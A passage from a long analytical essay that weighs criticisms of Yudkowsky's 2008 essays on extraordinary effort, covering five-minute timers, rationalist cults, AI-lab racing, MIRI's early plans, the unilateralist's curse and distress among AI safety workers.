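Some readers turned Yudkowsky's joke about five minutes, in "Use the Try Harder, Luke", into an exercise called a Yoda timer. They set a timer for five minutes and spend all of it on one problem. LessWrong's *Five minute timers* page collects posts on the subject, including that essay, "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" and posts as recent as April 2025.

CFAR teaches the exercise under the name "resolve cycles". *Resolve Cycles*, a chapter of its handbook, gives these steps:

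1. Choose a problem, large or small.
2. Set a timer for five minutes and try to solve the problem completely. Making a plan doesn't count, and anything left for later should be almost effortless.
3. If that fails, spend five minutes listing actions that would each take five minutes or less.
4. Spend another five minutes on the most promising action.

The handbook's examples include a marathon, a car registration that is two months overdue, and a document that seems to need ten or fifteen hours of work. People often assume that an old problem must have a difficult solution, so they never check for an easy one, even though checking takes only five minutes.

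According to CFAR, the timer lets people stop doing things that usually slow them down. They don't need to keep asking whether the work is worthwhile, because they will lose only five minutes if it isn't. They can consider silly or embarrassing ideas, and they don't need to save their energy. Some people do better with a harsh attitude and others with a playful one. The handbook advises taking breaks because many people find the exercise tiring.

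Yoda timers train a lower level of effort than the one Yudkowsky wanted most. The LessWrong writer alkjash included them in *Hammertime*, a course of daily exercises, and wrote that it might be enough to make desperate efforts all the time, meaning to do familiar things as fast and as well as possible. A timer is a good way to start on a problem, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep working on it for ten years.

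CFAR calls the technique anecdotally strong, but says that its theory is untested and that it worked the theory out afterwards. The handbook cites research on related subjects, such as a finding that professors wrote more when researchers encouraged them to write briefly every day. That finding supports short, regular writing sessions, but it doesn't test an all-out attempt to solve a problem in five minutes.

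Users' reports have the same weakness. One reader of *Hammertime* used four five-minute timers and wrote a 900-word post in half an hour. Another had thought idly about a technical problem for two hours, then imagined that a loved one would die unless a solution came within five minutes, and found one in two minutes. This reader warned that the method was probably too extreme for many people. Neither report shows what would have happened without the timer, and the two hours of idle thought may have contributed much to the second reader's solution.

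An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Each participant would bring a problem, and researchers would randomly assign half of them to be told to solve it in five minutes and half to spend five minutes planning. A month later, someone who didn't know which instruction each person had received would judge whether the problem was solved. If 20% of the planning group and 30% of the other group had solved their problems, a study with about 290 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

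### Influence and self-selection

Even a successful test of the timers wouldn't show that the essays had brought people into AI safety. Those who read hundreds of posts about rationality and AI were already unusual, and some would probably have found the field another way. This table shows how misleading their testimony could be, using invented numbers for 10,000 readers:

| Effect of the essays | Readers | Work on AI safety after reading | Would have done so without reading |
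|---|---|---|---|
| Made no difference to someone who would enter the field | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Brought the reader into the field | 10 | Yes | No |
| Put the reader off the field | 4 | No | Yes |
| Made no difference to someone who would not enter it | 9,966 | No | No |

A survey of the field would find 30 readers, all of whom might sincerely say that the essays had inspired them. But 24 of the 10,000 would have entered the field without the essays, so the real gain is six. The four who were put off would not appear in the survey. Rose makes the same point about Open Philanthropy's data, which mostly records success stories. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven researchers, also warns about survivorship bias.

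The table also weakens the common objection that nearly all readers carried on as before. In this example, 99.7% of readers never work on AI safety, yet the essays increase the number who do by a quarter. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. A few dozen more people would have made a noticeable difference in a field that small, especially in the early years.

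The essays probably have less effect on people entering the field now. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Many capable people now want these jobs, so the field has less need for essays that persuade people to ignore their career prospects.

Researchers could separate the effect of the advice about effort from that of the argument about AI by randomly assigning volunteers to four groups. One would read only about the danger of AI, another only the essays on effort, a third both, and the last something unrelated. If the supporters are right, the group that read both should do more than the group that read only about the danger. If Soares's experience is typical, those two groups should do about the same amount.

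So few people enter AI safety that this experiment would need a very large sample. If 0.2% of people entered the field after reading only about the danger and 0.3% did after also reading the essays, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller sample would be enough if they measured something more common, such as whether people finish a difficult introductory course. That wouldn't show whether the essays lead people to change careers, but it would test whether they make people work harder.

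A cheaper study would compare people already in the field who first met the argument about AI through Yudkowsky with those who met it through Bostrom's work or the blog Wait But Why. Researchers could match them by age, education and year of entry, then check how many were still working on the problem five years later and how many had moved to a harder or less fashionable part of it. People who chose to read Yudkowsky might have been more persistent to begin with, so the researchers would also need a record of what they had done before. Soares's old website is a small example of such a record. He says its articles grew increasingly influenced by Yudkowsky's posts, so anyone can check the change in his thinking without relying on his memory. The website can't show a similar change in his dedication, because he had been working on his plans to save the world for years before he wrote it.

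## The view that the essays encouraged grandiosity

Critics worry about the same passages on a few extraordinary people that supporters quote. A reader who believes that humanity's future depends on a handful of unconventional people may decide to count themselves among them. Critics say such readers overrate their own judgement and stop respecting the rules, institutions and need for consent that would normally keep them from acting on it.

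An example with invented numbers shows why the combination is dangerous. Suppose a plan that breaks some rule would either raise or lower humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and nobody knows which. With eight billion people alive, that change amounts to 8,000 lives on average. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of being right about the plan expects to save 0.6 × 8,000 − 0.4 × 8,000 = 1,600 lives. If people like them are right only 45% of the time, the plan loses 800 lives on average. If the plan's effect were ten times larger, the person would expect to save ten times as many lives and feel more strongly that they had to act, but would do ten times as much harm on average.

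### The passages behind the charge

In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky says he tends to imagine a small, privately funded team building the first powerful AI, a "brain in a box in a basement". He warns that someone facing a hard enough task may have to "bypass the System". He also sees "a kind of awful justice" in humanity's dependence on a few such people.

The essays also rank people. Robert Aumann won a Nobel Prize and proved a famous theorem about how rational people should respond to disagreement, but he is a believing Orthodox Jew. Yudkowsky takes this as proof that knowing the mathematics isn't enough, and says it takes a desperate effort "to rise above the level of Robert Aumann". A teenage atheist could easily conclude that they were already above Aumann's level. *On Doing the Impossible* describes most AGI researchers as merely "above-average scientists", and *Shut Up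 and Do the Impossible!* ends by saying that "adult problems" become visible only at the highest level of effort.

Some early readers noticed the tone. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Another ridiculed the idea that only heroic self-restraint kept Yudkowsky and his colleagues from writing code that would destroy creation. This commenter was rude but made the serious point that people who never test their position can't be shown to be wrong.

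The belief that a few people matter a great deal is sometimes correct. If only ten people work on a problem that affects everyone, each does about a tenth of the work. Their work is important, but they may still be bad at it, and they have fewer colleagues who could point out their mistakes.

### Brennan's interviews

The most detailed evidence about what happened to readers comes from Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in August 2025, which is about small, high-demand groups that ask for unusual commitment and control over their members' lives. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups around the rationalist community, and spoke to others who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. As a result, people spoke unusually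 frankly, though a stranger might have asked harder questions.

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan leaves those unnamed for privacy. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader, Brent Dill, borrowed ideas from a role-playing game about magic. Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of the mind. Some of its researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and later came to believe in the occult. The third named group, the Zizians, became notorious for violence.

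Several interviewees said that Yudkowsky's posts provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads the posts as implicitly promising that anyone who learns to think properly can solve their own problems and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. Some newcomers therefore hope for an authority who will perfect them and give them a part in the plan. Instead, they meet ordinary people and learn techniques they could have learned from a statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Brennan doesn't think Yudkowsky wants to lead a cult. Yudkowsky stays out of community-building, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

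Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the group's beliefs were the main problem, though academics who study abusive groups often treat members' beliefs as an excuse for control that really comes from threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, acting on everything a belief implies, and who pursue their goals even when that means doing something unusual or breaking rules. These habits helped them be right early about COVID-19 and the risks of AI. But someone who acts on a new theory of psychology depends on the theory being true, while the results of the normal way of doing things are known because many people have tried it.

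The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that distrust of experts can leave people more dependent on others. Someone decides that society is wrong about something important, finds that they can't do better alone, and looks for a person who can. Such people "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities", she said. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any sacrifice to cure him would be worthwhile. This reasoning has the same structure as the calculation about 8,000 lives, and it fails for the same reason if a follower has misjudged him.

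Brennan blames grandiosity for part of the trouble. An interviewee who knew the Zizians called their outlook "a story in which they matter", one that justified doing strange things. Because it gave every action great meaning, members found it hard to tell large matters from small ones. A gunfight with the police could seem no more exceptional than an argument about who had washed the dishes. Brennan thinks the early rationalist writings, including Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, encouraged this by presenting a lone hero who defies an uncaring world. The real work of reducing risks from AI involves a lot of paperwork and small changes to code.

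One of Brennan's own cases shows that such a story can also do some good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. On tired mornings he would tell himself that "the lightcone", the future of the observable universe, depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. The thought was grandiose, but he did learn to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities for AI safety and global health.

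Brennan attributes the difference to his community, which helped him turn his idealism into practical skills. When asked about daily life, people from Benton House and similar groups mentioned driving lessons, first jobs and someone scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People from the groups that went wrong remembered tense ten-hour conversations, including one about whether eating the last chip showed selfish intentions. Even within Leverage, teams with a goal in the outside world, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to function better than those that spent their days analysing one another.

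These comparisons suggest that a feeling of cosmic importance is less dangerous when people have work that can visibly fail. Programmers who overrate themselves will find out when their program doesn't run, but someone trying to understand their housemates' hidden motives gets no similar feedback. Isolation removes another check. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and socialised together, and its teams kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier teams couldn't see what was going wrong elsewhere.

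Ten interviews can't show how common any of this is. Brennan started with groups that had become notorious, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Testing this would require counting abusive groups among comparable young people who had moved to an expensive city for a cause, including those who had never heard of Yudkowsky.

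Brennan's advice would be sensible whether or not the essays encouraged grandiosity. Brennan advises people to have several circles of friends, keep their work separate from their housing and therapy, and distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in permission to hurt someone. Brennan also asks the wider community to be honest about how hard it is to get a job in AI safety, and not to treat the lives of people who can't get one as pointless.

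### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who want to use technology to transcend human limits. Brennan links them to six violent deaths. Interviewees told Brennan that the group acted on an obscure version of decision theory in which a person should always escalate when threatened, and that its members had argued for it long before any violence. Brennan calls the account speculative because the group has no former members who could describe it from the inside.

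Yudkowsky has written a lot about decision theory, but none of the 2008 essays tells readers to answer every threat with a bigger one. Any connection to the essays lies in a more general willingness to act on a conclusion that other people find absurd. Brennan also mentions a man accused of killing the main witness in a case against several members. Before his arrest, the man seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. If the accusation is true, a text can influence a reader its author barely knows, but the text in this case was the leader's blog rather than Yudkowsky's essays.

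### Companies that race to save the world

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, makes a broader criticism of heroic responsibility, the refusal to let rules or superiors excuse a failure. Dai argues that it, "or something equivalent", helps explain why several companies are racing to build superintelligence. Each company says, and perhaps believes, that it has to take part to save the world. Together they force an enormous change on everyone else, who never agreed to it.

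Dai argues that because people struggle to notice their own biases, societies limit what any one person can do, for example through informed consent, company boards and the separation of powers. Someone who feels personally responsible for the result has a reason to override these limits whenever they get in the way. People who admire that attitude also find it harder to criticise others for overriding them. Dai's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Altman was running the company again within days. If he believed the board was obstructing the company's mission, heroic responsibility would seem to oblige him to fight back.

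People inside the companies have also complained about racing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said he thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In these statements, neither man attributed the race to Yudkowsky's ideas.

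A defender of heroic responsibility replied to Dai that most of the people who run these companies don't have it. In the defender's opinion, they mainly want power, and Altman is the clearest case. On this view, someone motivated by responsibility will keep working on a problem after it goes out of fashion and will give up money or prestige for ethical reasons, while someone who wants power will change causes when another offers better rewards. The defender also thought the financial incentives around AI were enough to distort anybody's judgement.

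Dai asked whether the difference matters if power corrupts most people anyway. The defender doubted that power corrupts most people, and offered as counterexamples Francis Bacon, James Watt and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983. Bacon is a poor example, because he lost his post as Lord Chancellor in 1621 after confessing to corruption. Petrov is a better one. The defender argued, plausibly, that Petrov's position gave him influence over one specific decision, whereas a billion dollars can buy almost anything, so many more people will try to manipulate whoever has it.

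Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky has repeatedly told people to keep their moral rules when the stakes are high, so anyone who uses heroic responsibility to excuse underhanded tactics has misunderstood it. Dai answered that people will predictably misunderstand it because the desire for status and power is so deep-seated.

Dai and the defender may disagree less than they seem to. In another discussion, Dai described the wish to be the hero who saves the world as a cover for seeking power and status. On that view, the idea of saving the world could still matter even if no chief executive sincerely believed in it, because a company needs hundreds of talented employees, and some of them would refuse to join a race for money alone. But Dai concedes, with the phrase "or something equivalent", that the attitude may not have come from Yudkowsky. Founders told themselves that only they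 could be trusted with a new technology long before 2008, so the argument is better as a warning about the attitude than as an account of what the essays caused.

### MIRI's plan to build it first

The charge of grandiosity is easier to document against Yudkowsky's own institute. In a video posted online in 2011, he said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "go and actually build one". He summed up the institute's founding logic as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai recalls arguing against this plan as early as 2004.

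Dai argues that having a small team build Friendly AI quickly and in secret would have been a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because such a team can't check its own work well enough. Cryptographers publish their security proofs for the whole field to attack, and some systems "proved" secure still turned out years later to rest on a false assumption. Friendly AI is much less well understood, and a secret team would have had far fewer critics. Nobody had also written down a legitimate way to decide how to govern such a powerful machine. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's designs were nowhere near working, because otherwise the institute might well have destroyed the world.

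Yudkowsky did think about what other people would want. In a 2007 essay, "Applause Lights", he asked which is more democratic, a consortium of republics whose AI reflects all their usual lobbying, or an AI that rebels build in a basement and instruct to poll everyone on Earth and obey the majority. This is a good question about the result, but nobody else gets to vote on whether the rebels should build the AI, or on whether they have made a mistake that would kill people before they could be polled.

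One commenter who had worked towards a more limited version of the plan agreed that governance, public distrust and extreme concentration of power were very serious concerns, but would still "pretty plausibly" have said to go ahead if a safe design had survived thorough checking. The commenter thinks nobody should build AGI, and would consider building it mainly if someone else was about to. Even with those conditions, the comment is a candid example of what critics mean by weakened respect for consent.

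Others objected to Dai's description. One, who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered the plan as making technical progress, helping a public research field grow and improving the judgement of important decision-makers. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky was saying by 2013 that the work didn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He wanted a project with a far higher level of concern than any he saw at the time. MIRI (2025) says technical research was its main focus until about 2022, when it turned to warning the public about the race.

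That last change counts against the charge of grandiosity, because people who think they alone can save the world don't usually announce that their approach isn't working and ask governments to stop everyone. Defenders had predicted years earlier that a small, careful team would be able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe, and something like that happened. But it took a long time, and by then other people had learned to see superintelligence as a prize.

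### Yudkowsky and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Some critics go further and hold Yudkowsky partly responsible for the companies themselves. An article that Dai summarises reports that Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was needling a public critic of his company at the time, which makes his praise somewhat less credible.

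These reports are evidence of Yudkowsky's personal influence, but they are little evidence of the essays' influence. He gave the talk in 2000, eight years before he wrote the essays, and at that time he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. An introduction to an investor doesn't require anyone to have read the essays. Legg had certainly read at least one of them, but in his comment under it he rejected the advice to solve safety first.

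One of Dai's critics doubted that Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI had sped up the race, and guessed that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis had never regarded the institute as a serious competitor. The critic thought that Yudkowsky probably had sped up the race by telling people loudly how important superintelligence would be, but that this had also helped to create the field of alignment research. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj raises a similar worry, that being right about AI may have led effective altruists towards helping to build it.

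This is a different problem from grandiosity, because a modest person who warned investors that AI would become immensely powerful could have started the same race.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning people with good judgement can do harm if each is prepared to act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people could each take the same harmful action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the action is good. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

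The group can protect itself by requiring several people to agree before anyone acts, but those people may also block something useful. The last column below assumes that each person has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good action.

| How many of the ten must agree | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a good action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
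| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

In this example, asking for one more opinion removes more than half of the danger and has almost no downside. Requiring everyone to agree is as bad as letting anyone act, but it leads to too little action instead of too much. This is roughly what Yudkowsky complains about when he describes people who won't consider anything unusual. A majority vote largely avoids both problems.

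The figures depend on people making their mistakes independently. If all ten learned to think from the same blog, they may share its errors. In the extreme case, where they are always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful action falls to 10%, but a majority vote no longer helps, because the majority will also be wrong 10% of the time. Second opinions are therefore much more useful when they come from outsiders, and Brennan also recommends consulting outsiders.

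A company in a race might answer that its restraint is pointless because somebody else will go ahead. In the example, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will act. The tenth person's restraint would still prevent the harm 39% of the time, which is a lot if the harm is a catastrophe. The excuse gets stronger as the number of rivals grows, so a binding agreement between them is worth more than any one company's good intentions.

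Heroic responsibility affects the unilateralist's curse by changing how people interpret others' inaction. If nine capable people have considered an idea and decided not to act on it, that is some evidence that the idea is bad. A reader who expects other people to be timid or conventional will instead take their inaction as a sign that he or she must act.

### Yudkowsky's warnings about pride and rules

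Yudkowsky saw part of this danger. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* opens with a man who had planned to build an AGI until Yudkowsky convinced him that he had to take safety into account. The man cried out that he had almost destroyed the world and called himself a villain. When Yudkowsky recognised his own mistake in 2002, he decided that saying "I almost destroyed the world!" would be "too prideful", because it would have confirmed his importance when his ego deserved "a major punch to the stomach". He also rejected the opposite excuse, that he hadn't come close to doing harm because he had never had any working code.

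The passage is perceptive because guilt can be as flattering as pride. Brennan found this in the groups that went wrong, where members could enjoy being the kind of people who would sacrifice everything for their beliefs. Yudkowsky responded by changing what he was doing without making a drama of it, and a reader who did the same would be fairly well protected against grandiosity. But in the same essay he dares doubters to name anyone else who intends to build an AGI, admits they don't know how, and is trying to find out.

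*Make an Extraordinary Effort* also contains more caution than its critics usually mention. Yudkowsky says it is a useful heuristic to keep things as ordinary as possible, and concedes that the risks of departing from it add up. But his advice to break rules only for an overwhelmingly good reason still leaves the decision to the person who wants to break them.

He gave a better answer in "Ethical Injunctions", posted on 20 October 2008, twelve days after the last of the essays. It argues that there are some things people shouldn't do even when the argument for doing them seems excellent. His reason, which he had explained earlier that month, was that humans evolved in tribes where people benefited from seizing power, and those who seized it often sincerely believed that it was for everyone's good. A person who finds a persuasive argument for taking control should therefore be suspicious of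 their own thinking. Brennan recommends that rationalists talk more about such injunctions, apparently because too few of them do.

Nobody has measured how many readers heed these warnings. Most readers evidently do nothing alarming, and Brennan says that most rationalists adjust well to how mundane the work is. But if 100,000 people read the essays and 99.9% of them took the cautions to heart, 100 would not, and one is enough for the unilateralist's curse to apply. One LessWrong commenter worried about readers who translate "work hard" into "do some crazy violent action", and recalled someone asking why people who fear AI don't support a terrorist group to kill AI researchers.

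Researchers could at least test the effect on ordinary readers. They could randomly assign volunteers to read the essays as published, the essays without the warnings, or the essays with "Ethical Injunctions", and then ask whether they would deceive a board to prevent a disaster. If the first two groups were equally willing, that would suggest the warnings have little effect. The experiment would be far too small to detect the rare reader who turns to violence, so an author who wants to prevent violence has to rule it out in the same essay that asks for extraordinary effort. Yudkowsky put his firmest prohibitions in separate posts, which a reader looking for inspiration could easily skip.

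## The view that the essays caused distress

Readers who take the essays to heart can suffer even if they break no rules and join no strange group. Some critics think the essays harm conscientious people most, by giving them a duty they can neither fulfil nor give up.

### From danger to guilt

The proposed explanation is that distress comes from four linked beliefs: everything is at stake, no effort is enough, failure is one's own fault, and comfort is a way of running away. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays contain only some of these beliefs.

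The belief that everything is at stake comes from "Beyond the Reach of God", which argues that nothing prevents human extinction. "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!" adds that no amount of effort can substitute for a solution. "Trying to Try" rejects having done one's best as an excuse. The instruction to blame oneself for every failure came only three years later, in Harry Potter's speech about heroic responsibility.

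The escapes from the "awful tension" that Yudkowsky criticised don't include rest, such as taking a weekend off. But people who work on such problems often extend the criticism to rest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the presenter Luisa Rodriguez describes having to face the thought that every moment of board games or holiday is time not spent reducing the danger. She wasn't discussing Yudkowsky, so people can evidently reach this belief without him.

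Some invented numbers show why it is so persuasive. Suppose 1,100 people work on AI safety for ten years and together lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. If each of them works 2,500 days, one day of one person's work lowers the risk by about 0.0000036 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, a day off then seems to cause about 290 deaths. Yudkowsky once argued for hurrying superintelligence in much the same way. The calculation about days off wrongly assumes that every day of work is equally useful and that exhausted people work as well as rested ones, but a worried reader may not check these assumptions.

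The essays' demand for effort may also relieve some of the fear. According to Rodriguez (2026), some people who work on such risks said they felt less anxious once they began concrete work. A reader who accepted the argument about danger but had no way to act on it might feel worse.

### Jessica Taylor's account

The most detailed first-hand account is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, whom Brennan also interviewed. After a master's degree at Stanford, Taylor turned down a research job at Google and joined MIRI in 2015. She enjoyed the work at first and thinks she did some of her best research there. She left in June 2017 and had a psychotic episode that autumn. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for several days she barely moved because she was afraid of harming the people around her. She spent one or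 two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and then had months of severe depression.

Taylor connects her illness with conditions at MIRI and in the social circle it shared with CFAR. In 2017 the leaders of both organisations came to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before. MIRI became secretive, and managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion of timelines could speed its arrival. She spent most of her free time within the community, where people often tried to fix one another's psychological problems, a practice they called "debugging". She grew distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work mattered so much.

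Ideas from the essays appear in two parts of this account. People at MIRI believed they could make progress faster than everyone else partly because they were "actually trying", much like the distinction in "Trying to Try". Taylor also remembers taking on more and more responsibility. She noticed ways other people weren't sufficient to solve the alignment problem, thought about her own special skills, and decided it was "uniquely my job to solve the problem". This eventually broke down, and Hoffman's argument against responsibility later made sense to her.

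She writes that people sometimes need to attempt hard things, and she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Taylor puts more weight on responsibility in her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She says the job led her to see herself as extremely powerful and likely to cause immense damage by default. She also considered it part of her work to think about scenarios in which an AI deliberately causes suffering on an enormous scale. She thinks these frightening ideas were less of a problem than being mostly unable to talk about them, because the people around her treated so much information as dangerous. In the weeks before she went into hospital, she writes, she took a psychedelic drug and then lost three nights of sleep.

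Taylor mentions two people in the wider community who died by suicide, and associates their deaths with intense guilt and efforts at self-improvement. Both had links to the splinter group around the Zizians' leader. The published accounts don't include enough information for an outsider to judge why either died.

### The dispute over what made her ill

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a different explanation in the comments under Taylor's first post. He blamed the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who later became a critic of it. Alexander said that people around Vassar combined psychedelic drugs with a deep distrust of ordinary society, and that several of them became psychotic. He revised this account after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related cases around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar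 might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread through the group, which Vassar denied.

Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that Vassar and other friends had decided to send her to hospital. She also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic and had had little to do with him. Two other people who had been ill wrote that Vassar wasn't the main cause, and one of them blamed casual drug use. Taylor guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her illness than Vassar had, but she was very unsure and thought the structure of the situation mattered more than any individual.

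Former colleagues disputed parts of Taylor's description of the workplace. She had understood Soares, then her manager, to mean that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available and that she could work out how to combine them. She found this absurd, and frightening if true. Soares answered that he hadn't thought it likely, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design.

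In the discussion of Taylor's first post, an outside reader described a pattern of secrecy, self-experiment and guilt in groups that think the future depends on them. Someone who had worked for CFAR since 2014 replied that this was mostly absent there, and that CFAR had no full-time research team, let alone a secret one, and mainly ran workshops. Others objected to Taylor's comparison with Leverage, which they thought had harmed people far more. Anna Salamon, who led CFAR at the time, conceded some of the criticism. She wrote that she had withheld information to keep control of people and plans, and that others went along with it partly because "we all got to feel as though we were important via our work".

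Drugs and lost sleep are well-known triggers of psychosis, and they explain the timing of Taylor's illness better than a job she had left months earlier. Her work better explains what her delusions were about, because delusions tend to draw on whatever already occupies a person. Someone who has spent two years thinking about how a researcher could destroy the world may come to believe that she has done it. Taylor's account is therefore good evidence that ideas about responsibility shaped what she feared, but weaker evidence that they made her ill.

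### Taking responsibility literally

In the comments under *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources compiled by Scammell and DivineMango (2022), Taylor argued that someone who takes heroic responsibility literally is responsible for everything bad that happens. Since terrible things keep happening, this person may decide that their own intentions must be evil. When another commenter asked whether this was the only reason she had reached that conclusion, she said that she had also overestimated her control over other people, and that her personality was probably a factor.

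At the time, Taylor hadn't thought she was taking heroic responsibility, because she hadn't taken charge of the whole problem. People around her encouraged her to take on more. She then felt very bad about accepting responsibilities for AI safety that she couldn't fulfil. She also feared that some blog posts she had written criticising rationalists would lead to the destruction of the world, and that it would be her fault.

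A commenter suggested how a useful habit could turn into this kind of guilt. Someone decides to treat every event as something they might be able to influence, which helps them notice options they would otherwise dismiss. But almost everything happens partly because they didn't prevent it. If they also refuse all excuses, they conclude that everything is partly their fault, which is the same mistake Harry makes in his speech.

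A defender answered that people can take responsibility for a problem they didn't cause. When heavy rain fell on Berkeley, someone on the defender's team had to take charge of protecting their property from water damage, and nobody thought that person had caused the rain. This version of the idea is much healthier, but it works best for problems of that size. One person can inspect a building and soon find out whether it flooded, but someone who takes responsibility for civilisation can't check it that way and will never know when they have done enough.

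Taylor thought it was incredibly rare for anyone to take heroic responsibility literally, so the idea isn't shown to be safe just because few people end up thinking they are evil. If one reader in 1,000 takes it literally and half of those become seriously distressed, only one reader in 2,000 is badly affected. A survey of 80 readers would then have about a 4% chance of including at least one such person, even though the idea would be dangerous for anyone who took it literally.

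A milder problem may be more common. The outside reader who had described the pattern of secrecy and guilt lived far from Berkeley and did not fear AI, but recognised something similar from graduate school. The reader had put great effort into self-improvement and envied colleagues who did much more research with no apparent struggle. The reader later thought they had perhaps been "trying hard to actually try" while their colleagues simply worked. Someone who constantly checks whether their effort is sincere has made effort their goal, which Yudkowsky had warned against.

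### What surveys have found

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, described a recent survey in his June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. His team questioned people working on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

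Very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But the median respondent picked six psychological problems from a list, and 52% said such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. Some 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt, and 54% anxiety or worry about their work.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common the same problems are elsewhere. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used a chatbot to find figures for young academics, and some of them look rather similar:

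| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Young academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of 6,320 doctoral students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students had such thoughts frequently |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health |
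| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of 15,626 doctoral students, across nine studies, had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |

The questions differ too much to rank the two groups from this table. It does suggest that ambitious young people in competitive jobs often report such problems, whether or not they think the world may end. Signs of distress are also common in the general population. Euronews (2026) reports that in interviews with 19,000 adults in 18 countries in early 2026, 68% showed at least mild signs of possible anxiety, stress or depression. Among people aged 18 to 24, the figure was 85%.

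Greenberg's sample is also small. If 80 people answered the question about burnout, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 11 percentage points. Bias in who responds could matter more. Suppose 1,000 people work in these fields and 400 of them have experienced burnout. If 12% of those 400 answer the survey but only 6% of the other 600 do, 57% of the 84 respondents will report burnout, although the true figure is 40%. The bias could also go the other way, because people who burned out and left the field are unlikely to answer.

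None of the main questions Greenberg lists is about Yudkowsky or what people had read. The survey can therefore show that many respondents feel guilty about their work, but not that the essays caused their guilt.

People who work closely with the field report similar problems. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, an office that houses people from many AI safety organisations, where its writer spent the summer of 2026. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes problems among clients in the field that its writer, a psychotherapist, thinks are highly specific to it. Therapists see people who have sought help, so this is better evidence about the kinds of distress that occur than about how common they are.

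### Other explanations

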